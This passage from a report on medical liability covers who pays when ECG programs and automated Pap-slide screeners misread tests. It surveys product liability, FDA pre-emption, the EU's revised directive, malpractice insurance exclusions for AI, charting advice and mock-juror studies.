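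The evidence that Sampson relied on the advertising was thin. His sister, a nurse, had recommended the clinic. His mother remembered the family looking at HeartWise's website together, but she also thought he would have gone on his sister's advice alone. Justice Cook, dissenting on this point, noted that Sampson wrote "Sister" on the form that asked how he had heard of the clinic and left the internet box blank. The majority still thought a jury should decide whether he had relied on the advertising. It did not rule on whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those questions with the trial judge.

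This kind of claim won't help most hospital patients, who don't choose the ECG machine and have never seen an advertisement for it. It is more useful against screening companies and makers of consumer devices that sell directly to worried people.

### Who can testify that a program was wrong?

A New Jersey court had been more receptive to a claim against a software company in *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2018). Melissa Sotillo, a gynecologist, was treating Michelle Skounakis for weight loss with a program designed by the company Dr. G's. When Skounakis stopped losing weight after almost six months, Sotillo followed the program and prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid hormone whose label warns against using it for weight control. Skounakis had also been taking phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant. Within fifteen days she died of a blocked coronary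 artery.

Her husband's expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, blamed the combination of drugs and said the program should not have included it. The trial judge excluded his testimony, in part because he was not a software expert, and the case then failed. The appeals court reversed and ordered a trial. Decter was testifying about whether the drugs suited the patient, which did not require him to know how the software worked. The opinion is unpublished and binds only the parties.

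By the same reasoning, a cardiologist who had never seen the program's code could tell a jury that a tracing showed a heart attack and the printout was wrong. That testimony would not prove that the program was bad, because even an excellent ECG program misreads some tracings. By contrast, a program that recommends a drug combination known to be dangerous has an obvious flaw.

Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, questions whether a "standard of care" can apply to a program at all, and whether practicing physicians know how accurate such a tool should be. A patient suing an ECG maker would probably need a second expert to compare the program's miss rate for the missed finding with those of competing programs. Evidence that the maker knew of the flaw and did not fix it would be stronger.

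### Is the program a product?

American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful. This helps a patient who cannot find out how a company wrote and tested its software. But the rule does not normally cover services or information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product.

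In the same opinion, the court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the result it was designed for. A printed ECG diagnosis seems closer to the chart than to the mushroom book.

HLC reports that courts have been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially if it informs or advises someone. Plaintiffs have a better argument when the software is part of a device. An ECG program built into a cart is part of a machine that is plainly a product, but a hospital may run the same program on a server. At present, a patient's rights might, strangely, depend on where the hospital installed the program.

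Even if the program counts as a product, the patient has to prove that it was defective. For a design claim, many states require evidence that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. The patient's expert would have to show, for instance, that a different rule for measuring the ST segment would have detected the heart attack without causing too many false alarms.

### Warnings, contracts and the physician in between

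Makers can also be liable for failing to warn about a product's dangers, but the learned intermediary doctrine protects them. According to Weiss, a drug maker in almost every state satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the physician, who decides what the patient should have. Courts also apply the doctrine to many medical devices. An ECG maker has a good defense to a claim that it should have warned the patient if it marks its readings "unconfirmed", lists their known weaknesses and tells physicians to check every tracing.

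Weiss wonders whether the doctrine might also protect Dr. G's if its program had told Sotillo to consult the drugs' labels. That would be generous to the company, since its program recommended what the label warned against.

The doctrine does not excuse a defective design or an inadequate warning. If an ECG maker knows that one version of its program regularly misses a particular kind of heart attack, a notice naming the version and the finding is much more useful to a cardiologist than a general instruction to check everything. The doctrine also assumes that the physician can use the warning. A cardiologist with the tracing on her screen can do so much more readily than a pathologist whose laboratory let AutoPap report a slide that nobody examined, although the maker could answer that the laboratory's physicians chose to use AutoPap that way.

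Makers will also dispute causation. Sotillo had to write the prescription before Skounakis could take the drugs, and Weiss expects that courts would hold her to a non-delegable duty to use her own medical judgment. An ECG maker could argue that the physician's careless signature was the real cause of the harm. But one person's foreseeable negligence does not usually excuse another's, and ECG makers surely know that busy physicians sometimes sign without looking closely. This argument seems more likely to reduce the maker's share of the blame than to eliminate it.

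Contracts between the maker and the hospital do not bind the patient, who never signed them, but a court may use them to decide who took on which task, as the Alabama court did. They may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. A hospital that indemnifies its software vendor could have to pay for the vendor's mistakes as well as its own.

### Pre-emption: how the device reached the market

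Federal law can block a suit against a maker completely. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The US Supreme Court has treated a jury's verdict as a possible state requirement, because a verdict that a device should have been safer effectively requires the maker to change it. Whether the Amendments bar a claim depends largely on how the FDA allowed the device onto the market.

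In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that federal law pre-empted the Riegels' claims about the design and labelling of a balloon catheter. The catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery when a doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. It had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding form of review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. Once a device is approved this way, its maker needs the FDA's permission to change the design or label in ways that affect safety.

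In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let Lora Lohr sue the maker of her failed pacemaker over its design. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker under section 510(k), which requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These reviews took about 20 hours on average. The Court reasoned that the FDA had compared the pacemaker with older ones and had not required any particular design, so a jury could find the design unsafe without contradicting a federal requirement.

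Cervical imagers and conventional ECG programs generally fall on opposite sides of this line.

| Device | Route to the American market | Can a patient attack its design? |
|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep Imaging System | Premarket approval, 2003 | Probably not |
| AutoPap, later sold as FocalPoint | Premarket approval (1998 for primary screening) | Probably not |
| Conventional ECG programs, such as GE's Marquette 12SL | 510(k) clearance | Usually yes |
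| Viz HCM, AI software for ECGs | De novo, 2023 | Unsettled |
| Genius Digital Diagnostics, AI software for cervical slides | De novo, 2024 | Unsettled |

A woman whose cancer the ThinPrep imager missed would therefore struggle to argue that it should have selected more than 22 fields, because the FDA approved the device with that design. She could bring a parallel claim, which relies on a state-law duty that matches a federal requirement. For example, she could claim that the imager in her laboratory did not meet its approved specifications, which the FDA already required it to meet. She cannot sue solely because the maker deceived the FDA, since the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that federal law pre-empts those suits too.

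Federal law can bar a suit even when the device was cleared under 510(k). In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a detailed FDA rule on tampon warnings barred a claim that the warning should have included more, even though tampons did not go through premarket approval. An ECG maker could make a similar argument if the FDA had prescribed the exact warning in dispute.

The de novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier equivalent, such as Viz HCM, which checks ordinary ECGs for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the disease that killed Joshua Sampson. When the FDA grants a de novo request, it usually sets "special controls" for that device type, such as performance tests and labelling. A maker can argue that these are specific federal requirements, as in *Riegel*, while a patient can reply that the maker is still free to choose its own design,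 as in *Lohr*. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The patient's argument seems stronger for design claims, and the maker's for warnings that the controls spell out.

Pre-emption protects device makers most when patients have the fewest other parties to sue. A patient with a misread ECG can usually sue both the maker and the physician who signed the report, but if AutoPap released a woman's slide without human review, she may be able to sue only the laboratory.

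### The hospital's own mistakes

Hospitals are vicariously liable for their employees' negligence, but many states also hold them responsible for their own failures. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed duties that a hospital owes directly to its patients, including maintaining safe and adequate equipment, overseeing everyone who practices medicine there, and enforcing adequate rules. All of these could apply to an ECG program.

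Alicia Sampson's cardiologist criticized Isaac Health for what would be a mistake in choosing a device. The program may have worked as intended, but by his account the clinic used it on the wrong patient. A hospital could make the same mistake by running an adult ECG program on children. It might also have to explain why it kept an old version for years after a more accurate one became available. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed the machine's text much less often after newer versions came in. But keeping an older program is not negligent in itself, and a patient would have to show that the newer version would have read her tracing correctly.

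Maintenance claims are simpler because jurors can understand them without learning to read an ECG. A technician may repeatedly attach the electrodes in the wrong places, or a hospital may ignore a maker's notice to install a correction. The maker would have reason to cite either failure in its defense.

Supervision mostly concerns who looks at the tracing, when, and what happens next. Cynthia Diggs's hospital required an official interpretation of every ECG, but hers came after she died. If a hospital waits until Monday to review Friday's tracings, or has no system for telling the emergency department that a cardiologist has changed a reading from "normal" to "infarct", the patient can blame the hospital even if each physician did their job carefully.

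The hospital also has information that no single physician has, because its system records the error each time a cardiologist corrects the machine. If those records show that the program keeps missing the same abnormality and nobody warns the emergency department, they could be as damaging as the coworker's complaint about the hurried screener in *Sander*.

A patient generally cannot make an American hospital pay for a defective device without proving negligence, because most courts treat hospitals as providing care rather than selling the equipment they use. France holds public hospitals liable for defective equipment even without negligence. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed France to keep this rule, in a case about a boy burned by a heated mattress during surgery in Besançon. The HSE's liability under its non-delegable duty in *Morrissey*, by contrast, still depended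 on negligence by the laboratories.

### Europe's new rules for software

The European Union has largely settled whether software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable, regardless of fault, for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's version applies however the supplier delivers the software, so it should not matter whether an ECG program runs on a cart or in the cloud.

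The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A correction changed the date from December 9. Machines already in hospitals remain under the old rules. A patient might argue that a major software update in 2027 creates a new product, but courts will have to decide how large an update must be to count as one.

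The patient must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. These powers should help patients most with opaque AI models and may help less with an older ECG program, whose rules an expert can examine one by one.

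Other changes also suit diagnostic software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a needed security update, while it still controls the software. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* mentions a separate long-stop deadline of 25 years, instead of the usual ten, for injuries that stay hidden. This could matter to a woman whose cancer appears long after an abnormal slide was missed.

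A wrong reading will not automatically count as a defect in Europe either. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect an ECG program to be perfect. But in a 2015 case about Boston Scientific pacemakers, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device could be defective because it belonged to a group with a potential defect, even without proof that the device itself was faulty. Every copy of a program version is the same, so evidence that one version missed heart attacks unusually often might support a claim by any patient whose ECG it read.

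The directive also requires the maker to compensate the patient in full when a defect and a third party's mistake both cause the harm. The maker could not reduce the patient's award with its usual argument that the cardiologist who signed the reading was at fault, although national law might let it recover part of the money from her afterwards.

Member states had to adopt national laws by December 9, 2026, and many were late. In August, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven (including Ireland) had taken initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is not in the EU. A directive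 does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so patients in late countries may have to rely on existing national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

National laws will differ. Germany keeps a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when the product was released, but Finland does not allow it. A company whose AI fails in a way no one could have foreseen might therefore avoid liability in Germany but not in Finland.

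### Dividing a $1 million award

Suppose an American jury awards a patient $1 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the physician, 30% to the device maker and 10% to the hospital. Assume the patient was not at fault, no damages cap applies, all three can pay, and the hospital does not employ the physician.

Under joint and several liability, or joint liability for short, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any one defendant. Whoever pays can normally recover the others' shares through contribution. The hospital might have to pay everything first and then pursue the physician for $600,000 and the maker for $300,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, and the patient has to collect from all three. If everyone pays, each defendant ends up paying the same amount under either rule. If the maker goes bankrupt, the other defendants bear the loss under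 joint liability, and the patient bears it under several liability.

If the maker is immune, perhaps because of pre-emption, the result under several liability depends on whether the jury may still assign it a share. If the jury may not, the physician's 60 points and the hospital's 10 become 60/70 and 10/70 of the award. For joint liability, the table assumes that the state does not subtract an immune party's share and that the two remaining defendants divide the award in the same proportions.

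| Rule | Physician pays | Maker pays | Hospital pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or several, nobody immune | $600,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint, maker immune | $857,143 | $0 | $142,857 | $1,000,000 |
| Several, maker immune and its share not counted | $857,143 | $0 | $142,857 | $1,000,000 |
| Several, maker immune but its share counted | $600,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

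So the maker's immunity costs the physician $257,143 under two of these rules and the patient $300,000 under the last. Proposals to give AI developers immunity would raise the same problem for many more devices.

State laws vary widely. Arizona, where *Diggs* arose, generally uses several liability and requires jurors to consider everyone who contributed to the injury, including people the patient could not have sued. In Arizona, the patient in this example would probably receive $700,000. New Jersey makes a defendant liable for the whole award if its share is at least 60%, so the physician would just meet the threshold and the hospital would owe its own share. In Alabama, defendants are jointly liable but generally have no right of contribution, so a physician who paid the full award could not make the others pay him back.

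Pre-emption may also affect whether a jury can count the maker's share of fault. A physician in Arizona would want the jury to attribute 30% of the harm to the imager's design, to reduce the damages the physician owes. The patient could answer that if federal law bars a jury from finding the design defective, it also bars that finding when it would benefit the physician. That argument is logical, but a court might reject it because the maker would not have to pay anything or change its device.

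Much of this matters less to the patient if the hospital employs the physician, because the hospital is then liable for the physician's 60% as well as its own 10%. It would owe $700,000 even under the rule that is worst for the patient.

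## How do malpractice insurers and risk managers treat reliance on the machine?

Few physicians would pay a $600,000 share of an award from their own savings, because most American physicians have malpractice insurance or an employer that covers them. The insurer then controls much of what happens after a wrong reading. Curi's *Medical Professional Liability Insurance Policy* (2025), a sample of the contract that a group of American insurers offers physicians, sets out this arrangement.

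Curi pays damages up to the policy's limits, plus legal costs. It chooses the lawyer and controls the defense, and the physician must not admit negligence without its written consent. Curi normally needs an insured physician's consent to settle, but once it has that consent it decides the terms alone. So a cardiologist who is sure she read a tracing correctly can insist on a trial, but she may personally owe any part of a verdict above her limits.

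ProAssurance's *The Future of Healthcare* (2026), a newsletter for insurance agents, mentions no premium discount or surcharge for how a physician uses machine readings. It announces base-rate increases of 4.7% to 8% in Missouri and Oklahoma, and mentions changes to the rates for some specialties and to the credits for risk management and for having no claims.

### Do malpractice policies exclude AI?

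Curi's policy has 20 exclusions, for matters such as billing, discrimination and data breaches, and none mentions AI or diagnostic software. A physician who carelessly accepts a wrong ECG printout has made an ordinary professional mistake, which the policy covers.

Some of the general exclusions could still leave a physician without cover. One excludes claims "arising out of allegations" of reckless conduct. If a patient's lawyer alleges that a cardiologist recklessly signed hundreds of tracings without looking at them, Curi might contest the claim, although it would have less reason to if the lawsuit also alleged simple carelessness. Another exclusion applies to a physician's work as medical director of an organization that the policy does not cover. A pathologist who directs such a laboratory might not be covered by her own policy if she is accused of supervising screeners badly.

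Curi also excludes liability that a physician takes on only by contract, such as a promise to cover a software vendor's losses. It excludes claims that arise from breaking a law, which might matter in Texas if a patient based a claim on the state's new AI rules. And it excludes services that differ from what the physician described when applying for insurance. A practice that told Curi a cardiologist over-reads every ECG should tell Curi if that stops.

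The Doctors Company, a large physician-owned insurer, has no AI exclusion either. Its chief operating officer, Deepika Srivastava, said so in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025), adding that the company would defend physicians against claims involving AI and might also pay the damages. It has since bought ProAssurance, according to ProAssurance's *Medical Misinformation* (2026), so its position now matters to many more physicians.

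Srivastava also said some other insurers were adding riders or special AI coverage, especially for practices that rely heavily on AI. These terms may treat FDA-approved tools differently from experimental ones, which would favor most ECG programs and cervical imagers. American malpractice insurers do not seem to have adopted a general AI exclusion in 2025 or 2026, but a rider can change an individual physician's coverage.

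### The exclusions in other policies

News reports about insurers excluding AI mostly concern general commercial policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injuries "arising out of" generative AI. One exclusion defines generative AI broadly, as a learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

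An older ECG program prints text, but it follows rules that people wrote, so it does not fit this definition well. A newer program that learned from millions of tracings might fit it. Either way, the exclusion should rarely affect a physician, because medical practices normally insure malpractice separately.

The AI exclusion could matter more to the company that made the program. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a version for products coverage, the insurance a manufacturer relies on when its product injures someone. A small software company with this exclusion may be unable to pay a patient who wins a lawsuit against it.

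The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" (National Law Review, *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*). Berkley intended it for policies covering company directors, the managers of benefit plans, and "errors and omissions", meaning professional mistakes. Physicians usually buy malpractice insurance as a separate product, but if a malpractice insurer copied Berkley's wording, a physician could lose her coverage merely because someone alleged that she relied on an AI reading.

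Insurers have good reason for concern because, as Lyons points out, AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical ones. A faulty ECG program could miss the same kind of heart attack in hundreds of hospitals, while a cardiologist's mistakes affect only her own patients. An insurer that covers physicians in many of those hospitals would benefit if the physicians examined the tracings themselves.

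### Britain's requirement of a human decision-maker

Medical Protection, a British-based organization that defends its members against claims and complaints, offers help with matters arising from AI only if a human remains the decision-maker (*New policy*, 2025). It excludes "fully autonomous" systems, meaning those where no clinician oversees the system or makes the final decision. Members must also use AI only within their own specialty or expertise.

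A cardiologist who over-reads an ECG easily meets these conditions. A general practitioner who cannot read ECGs and trusts the printout might not. A private clinic could also have trouble meeting them if it followed the British centers where no clinician interprets "normal" ECGs. The clinic could argue that a doctor was free to open any tracing, but Medical Protection could reply that the machine had made the decision about the tracing in question.

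The policy also excludes product liability claims, including claims "arising from failure, defects, or technical limitations of the systems". Missing subtle heart attacks is a technical limitation of an ECG program, so a literal reading would exclude many of the cases where a member needs help. The more natural reading is that Medical Protection will defend a member who misread a patient's tracing, but not one who designed or sold the program. A member is less able to insist on that reading than an insurance policyholder would be, because Dental Protection, part of the same group, states that all benefits of membership are discretionary.

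NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, says its existing schemes cover care involving AI. For British clinicians, the limits therefore matter most in private practice.

Medical Protection's parent organization has drawn attention to the gap these exclusions leave. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the organization's warning that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system, because the law does not clearly define such systems as products.

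### What insurers' closed claims show

Insurers' records of thousands of closed claims should be the best evidence of how often a machine reading contributes to a lawsuit. But no insurer appears to have published a count of claims in which a physician wrongly followed or rejected a machine's reading of an ECG.

The published studies mostly sort claims by something other than reliance on a machine. CRICO's *General Practitioners at Risk of Missing Cardiovascular Disease* (2017) describes 251 closed claims from The Doctors Company and CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals and doctors. In each, a patient alleged that a general practitioner had missed a cardiovascular diagnosis outside the hospital. These claims were more likely than others to involve severe injuries, and the patients often had conventional risk factors for heart disease. The Doctors Company's *Study of Emergency Department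 Diagnosis Malpractice Claims* (2021) covers care from 2014 to mid-2019 and looks for trends in diagnostic error.

CMPA's *Medico-legal risk* analyzes cases involving cardiologists in Canada, where the CMPA defends most physicians. Ischemic heart disease was the presenting condition in 95 of the 454 cases. The problems it lists include failing to document "changes seen on ECG", but that description does not show whether the computer's printed interpretation had already noted those changes.

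Insurers could record what the ECG machine printed, what the physician wrote, and which of them was right. In *System Dangers*, Troxel similarly classified 97 closed claims in which electronic health records had contributed to the harm. User factors played a part in 64% and system factors in 42%, with some claims involving both. In 7%, the system lacked an alert or other decision support.

The figures for cervical cytology are more informative about money but date from before imagers were common. Relias Media's *Automated Pap screening might lower liability risk* reports that in 1994 cervical and vaginal cytology accounted for a third of malpractice cases in anatomic pathology (the study of tissues and cells) but 77% of paid losses. A cytology case therefore cost nearly seven times as much, on average, as other cases in the field. The average payout on a cervical claim against a pathologist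 was $116,560 in 1995. These figures explain why laboratories worried about Pap tests, but they cannot show whether imagers later made lawsuits more or less common.

Claims data also may not show whether a person or a machine wrote the description of an ECG. In one CRICO case, a 50-year-old woman had a normal first ECG in an emergency department, but her pain increased and a physician assistant ordered another. The second tracing showed tall, peaked waves that could have meant too much potassium in the blood, a lack of blood to the heart, or a normal variant. The physician assistant interpreted it as normal, and the attending physician did not know about it. The patient died the next day, and the case settled for more than $1 million. CRICO quotes a description of the second ECG but does not say whether a person or the machine wrote it.

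Emily Aaronson, an emergency physician who advises CRICO, recommends that an attending physician review and sign every ECG before it goes to another clinician. She also wants hospitals to decide in advance who contacts the patient when a specialist changes a reading after discharge. This advice is better for preventing injuries than most of what insurers publish about AI, because it addresses ECGs that no senior physician has reviewed.

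By contrast, Srivastava says in Physicians Practice's *Tech at warp speed* (2026) that informed consent is the "No. 1 thing" her company advises when physicians use AI. That advice suits software that records conversations with patients, but it makes little sense to ask someone with crushing chest pain whether she objects to a computer reading her ECG.

### Should a physician write down why the machine is wrong?

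Risk managers often advise physicians to explain in the chart why they rejected a machine's finding. Ryan Shuirman, a lawyer in Raleigh, North Carolina, has recently seen many malpractice cases in which a computer's finding became the central issue. He gave Kusterbeck the example of a patient with chest pain whose ECG shows no obvious heart attack, but the computer prints "bundle branch block", a delay in the heart's electrical signal. The block may be unrelated to the pain, but later physicians may need to follow it up.

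Shuirman advises an emergency physician who disagrees with the computer's reading to write down why. Otherwise the patient's lawyer can argue that she ignored a reading that identified the exact problem that killed the patient. Even if she turns out to be wrong, the note shows that she considered the finding. Pilcher gives similar advice after describing the $6 million settlement, and also recommends repeating the ECG when slight changes cause concern.

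A note is especially useful for proving that the physician looked. The New Zealand specialist who could not remember whether he had seen an "abnormal" ECG would have had a much easier time if he had written one sentence in the chart. But a note does not make a bad reason defensible. In the $6 million case, a note saying "Computer reports ischemia, but patient is only 34" would have given the patient's lawyer a written admission that the physician had relied on age to dismiss a warning.

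Shuirman goes further and says "an argument can be made" for addressing every computer finding, although he acknowledges that many are insignificant. Suppose an emergency physician did this for 30 ECGs in a shift, each with three printed statements, and spent 20 seconds on each statement. She would spend half an hour of the shift writing these notes, mostly about findings that do not affect her patients.

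Explaining only disagreements with the machine takes much less time. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed about 50,000 machine readings over roughly 12 years. At 30 seconds each, explaining all of those changes would have taken about 35 hours a year for the whole hospital. Many of the changes were probably trivial, so explaining only the important ones would have taken even less time.

Commenting on every computer statement also creates a legal problem. If a physician usually does so and misses one, the patient's lawyer can ask why she was silent about the one that mattered. Her silence would mean much less if she normally commented only on important findings. A busy physician might try to avoid the problem by pasting "computer findings reviewed and considered" into every chart, but a lawyer could then show the jury the same sentence in 500 other charts.

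A more sensible rule is to explain a disagreement when the machine's finding, if true, would change the patient's care. "Possible infarct" in someone with chest pain needs an answer, but a minor variation that the machine has printed on the patient's last six ECGs usually does not. A written department policy would help a physician explain why she didn't address the minor variation. It would also count against her if she ignored the possible infarct, since she would have broken her department's rule.

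The confirming physician should also explain important disagreements with the computer's reading. Shuirman complains that when a radiologist does not mention a computer's finding, emergency physicians must guess whether the radiologist rejected it or considered it unimportant. A cardiologist who deletes "anterior infarct" without comment leaves anyone who has seen the original printout with the same uncertainty. A short note, such as "electrodes probably misplaced", would explain the deletion.

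Ordering another test is sometimes better than writing a note, and it carries little legal risk, at least for Canadian cardiologists. In ten years of closed cases, Calder, Neilson and colleagues (2020) found no expert criticism of a cardiologist for ordering too many cardiac tests (*Medico-legal cases involving cardiologists and cardiac test underuse or overuse*).

Deleting the machine's finding to avoid explaining it would be a serious mistake. ProAssurance's newsletter mentions a practice that planned to delete all AI suggestions and called the insurer's helpline for advice. The newsletter does not include the answer, but Curi's policy suggests that a cautious insurer would advise against deletion. Curi will not pay damages that a physician causes or worsens by altering medical records or failing to preserve them. The original reading may also survive on the hospital's server, where the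 patient's lawyer can find both the warning and the deletion.

### Papnet and the promise of fewer lawsuits

In the late 1990s, laboratories had to decide whether buying a machine would protect them from lawsuits. Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, sold Papnet, the device for rechecking negative slides. A screener made the final decision about any cells Papnet picked out.

Relias Media cited a report from the National Institutes of Health that even skilled and diligent screening could miss 20% of abnormalities. In about half of these cases, the sample was inadequate, so rescreening could not help. In the other half, the screener had overlooked abnormal cells that Papnet might find.

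Risk managers disagreed about whether this justified the cost. West Florida Medical Center Clinic in Pensacola considered Papnet in August 1997, partly to reduce its liability. Its pathologists were unenthusiastic, and insurers were unlikely to pay the roughly $40 per test. The clinic decided to concentrate on persuading women to come for annual tests and following up abnormal results.

The clinic's caution made financial sense, at least if the aim was to save on lawsuits. A laboratory that rescreened 18,000 slides a year at $40 each would have billed $720,000, about as much as six average payouts on cervical claims. The comparison leaves out the value of finding a cancer early, which was a much better reason to use Papnet. It also leaves out that laboratories could pass the cost to patients while keeping the legal benefit.

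Lawyers and commentators disagreed about whether a laboratory or clinician could be liable for not using the machine. Jack Bierig, general counsel of the College of American Pathologists, said that Papnet was not part of the standard of care and that the existence of a new technology did not oblige anyone to use it. His organization represented the pathologists whom patients would have sued, but Neil Rosen, a Pittsburgh lawyer who had dealt with such cases, agreed. Rosen added that a laboratory that chose to use Papnet would have to use it correctly.

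Oncology NEWS International's *Reducing Malpractice Risk From False-Negative Pap Smear Tests* warned physicians that the standard of care could shift as automated screening spread, and that patients might then sue them for failing to recommend it. It advised telling every patient about automated screening and recording her decision. If she declined and later received a false negative result, the article argued, she would find it "very hard to argue medical negligence".

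A woman's decision to decline a $40 Papnet recheck gives only limited protection against malpractice claims. She accepts that no machine will look for the screener's mistakes, but she does not agree to careless screening. Her decision would be a good defense to a claim that her doctor should have offered Papnet, but a poor one for a laboratory whose screener had missed obvious cancer cells.

Telling patients about Papnet could also cause friction between physicians. *ECRI* (1998), a trade article, summarizes a report on the problem by ECRI, a nonprofit organization that evaluates medical devices. To reduce the laboratory's legal risk, a pathologist might tell gynecologists and family doctors about automated screening. Those doctors might then worry that patients could sue them for not passing the information on, and resent the pathologist. A pathologist who depended on them for business had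 to weigh the lost goodwill against the legal benefit. Some lawyers told ECRI that the pathologist's announcement was unlikely to change the other doctors' liability, but ECRI considered it unclear whether those doctors had a duty to tell patients.

Courts do not seem to have settled the question. None of these 1998 articles names a patient who sued over not being offered Papnet, or who used a Papnet result to prove a screener negligent. Neuromedical Systems went bankrupt in 1999, which left little time for such cases to reach an appeal.

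A patient could have tried the second approach by having an old negative slide run through Papnet after her cancer diagnosis. If Papnet highlighted abnormal cells, that would help her prove they were on the slide, which is the first question in *Penney*. It would not prove that a careful screener should have found them, because the machine had already picked them out from thousands of normal cells. Her case would have been much stronger if the laboratory had used Papnet when it first read the slide, and the screener had looked at the highlighted cells and still called the slide negative.

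## How does a machine's reading change jurors' verdicts?

Researchers can learn little from real verdicts about how jurors react to a machine's reading, because no two trials differ only in the machine's output. They have instead given mock jurors accounts of a medical error that are identical except for what the machine advised or found and how the physician responded. None of the experiments described here used an ECG or a cervical slide, so applying their results to either requires justification.

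### Accepting or rejecting a computer's advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge a physician treating a woman for ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the decision harmed the patient in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers included 1,356 in the analysis and excluded the rest, nearly all for failing comprehension checks.

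In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI advised | Physician | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
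|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Unsurprisingly, all four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to use the standard dose, which went against both the computer and ordinary practice. It is odder that Americans rated refusing to give five times the usual dose no higher than agreeing to give it, and slightly lower in 2020 (bottom row). Refusing was standard care, which malpractice law traditionally protects.

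The preference for following the computer had weakened by 2023. Accepting the computer's advice raised Americans' ratings by about 1.2 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second, averaged over both kinds of advice. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the replication's question was also worded slightly differently.

These results suggest that jurors would be somewhat more lenient toward a physician who accepted a machine's wrong reading of "normal" than toward one who rejected a correct reading of "infarct". However, they may be less lenient toward a cardiologist, who can check the reading against the tracing.

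Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI, so the results cannot show whether agreeing with the AI helps a physician's defense or disagreeing with it hurts that defense.

### A brain bleed that the AI caught

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues added that comparison in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025), the team recruited 1,334 adults living in the United States. Participants read about a radiologist whom a patient or family was suing for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

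The study randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case. The results come from *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
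| It also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

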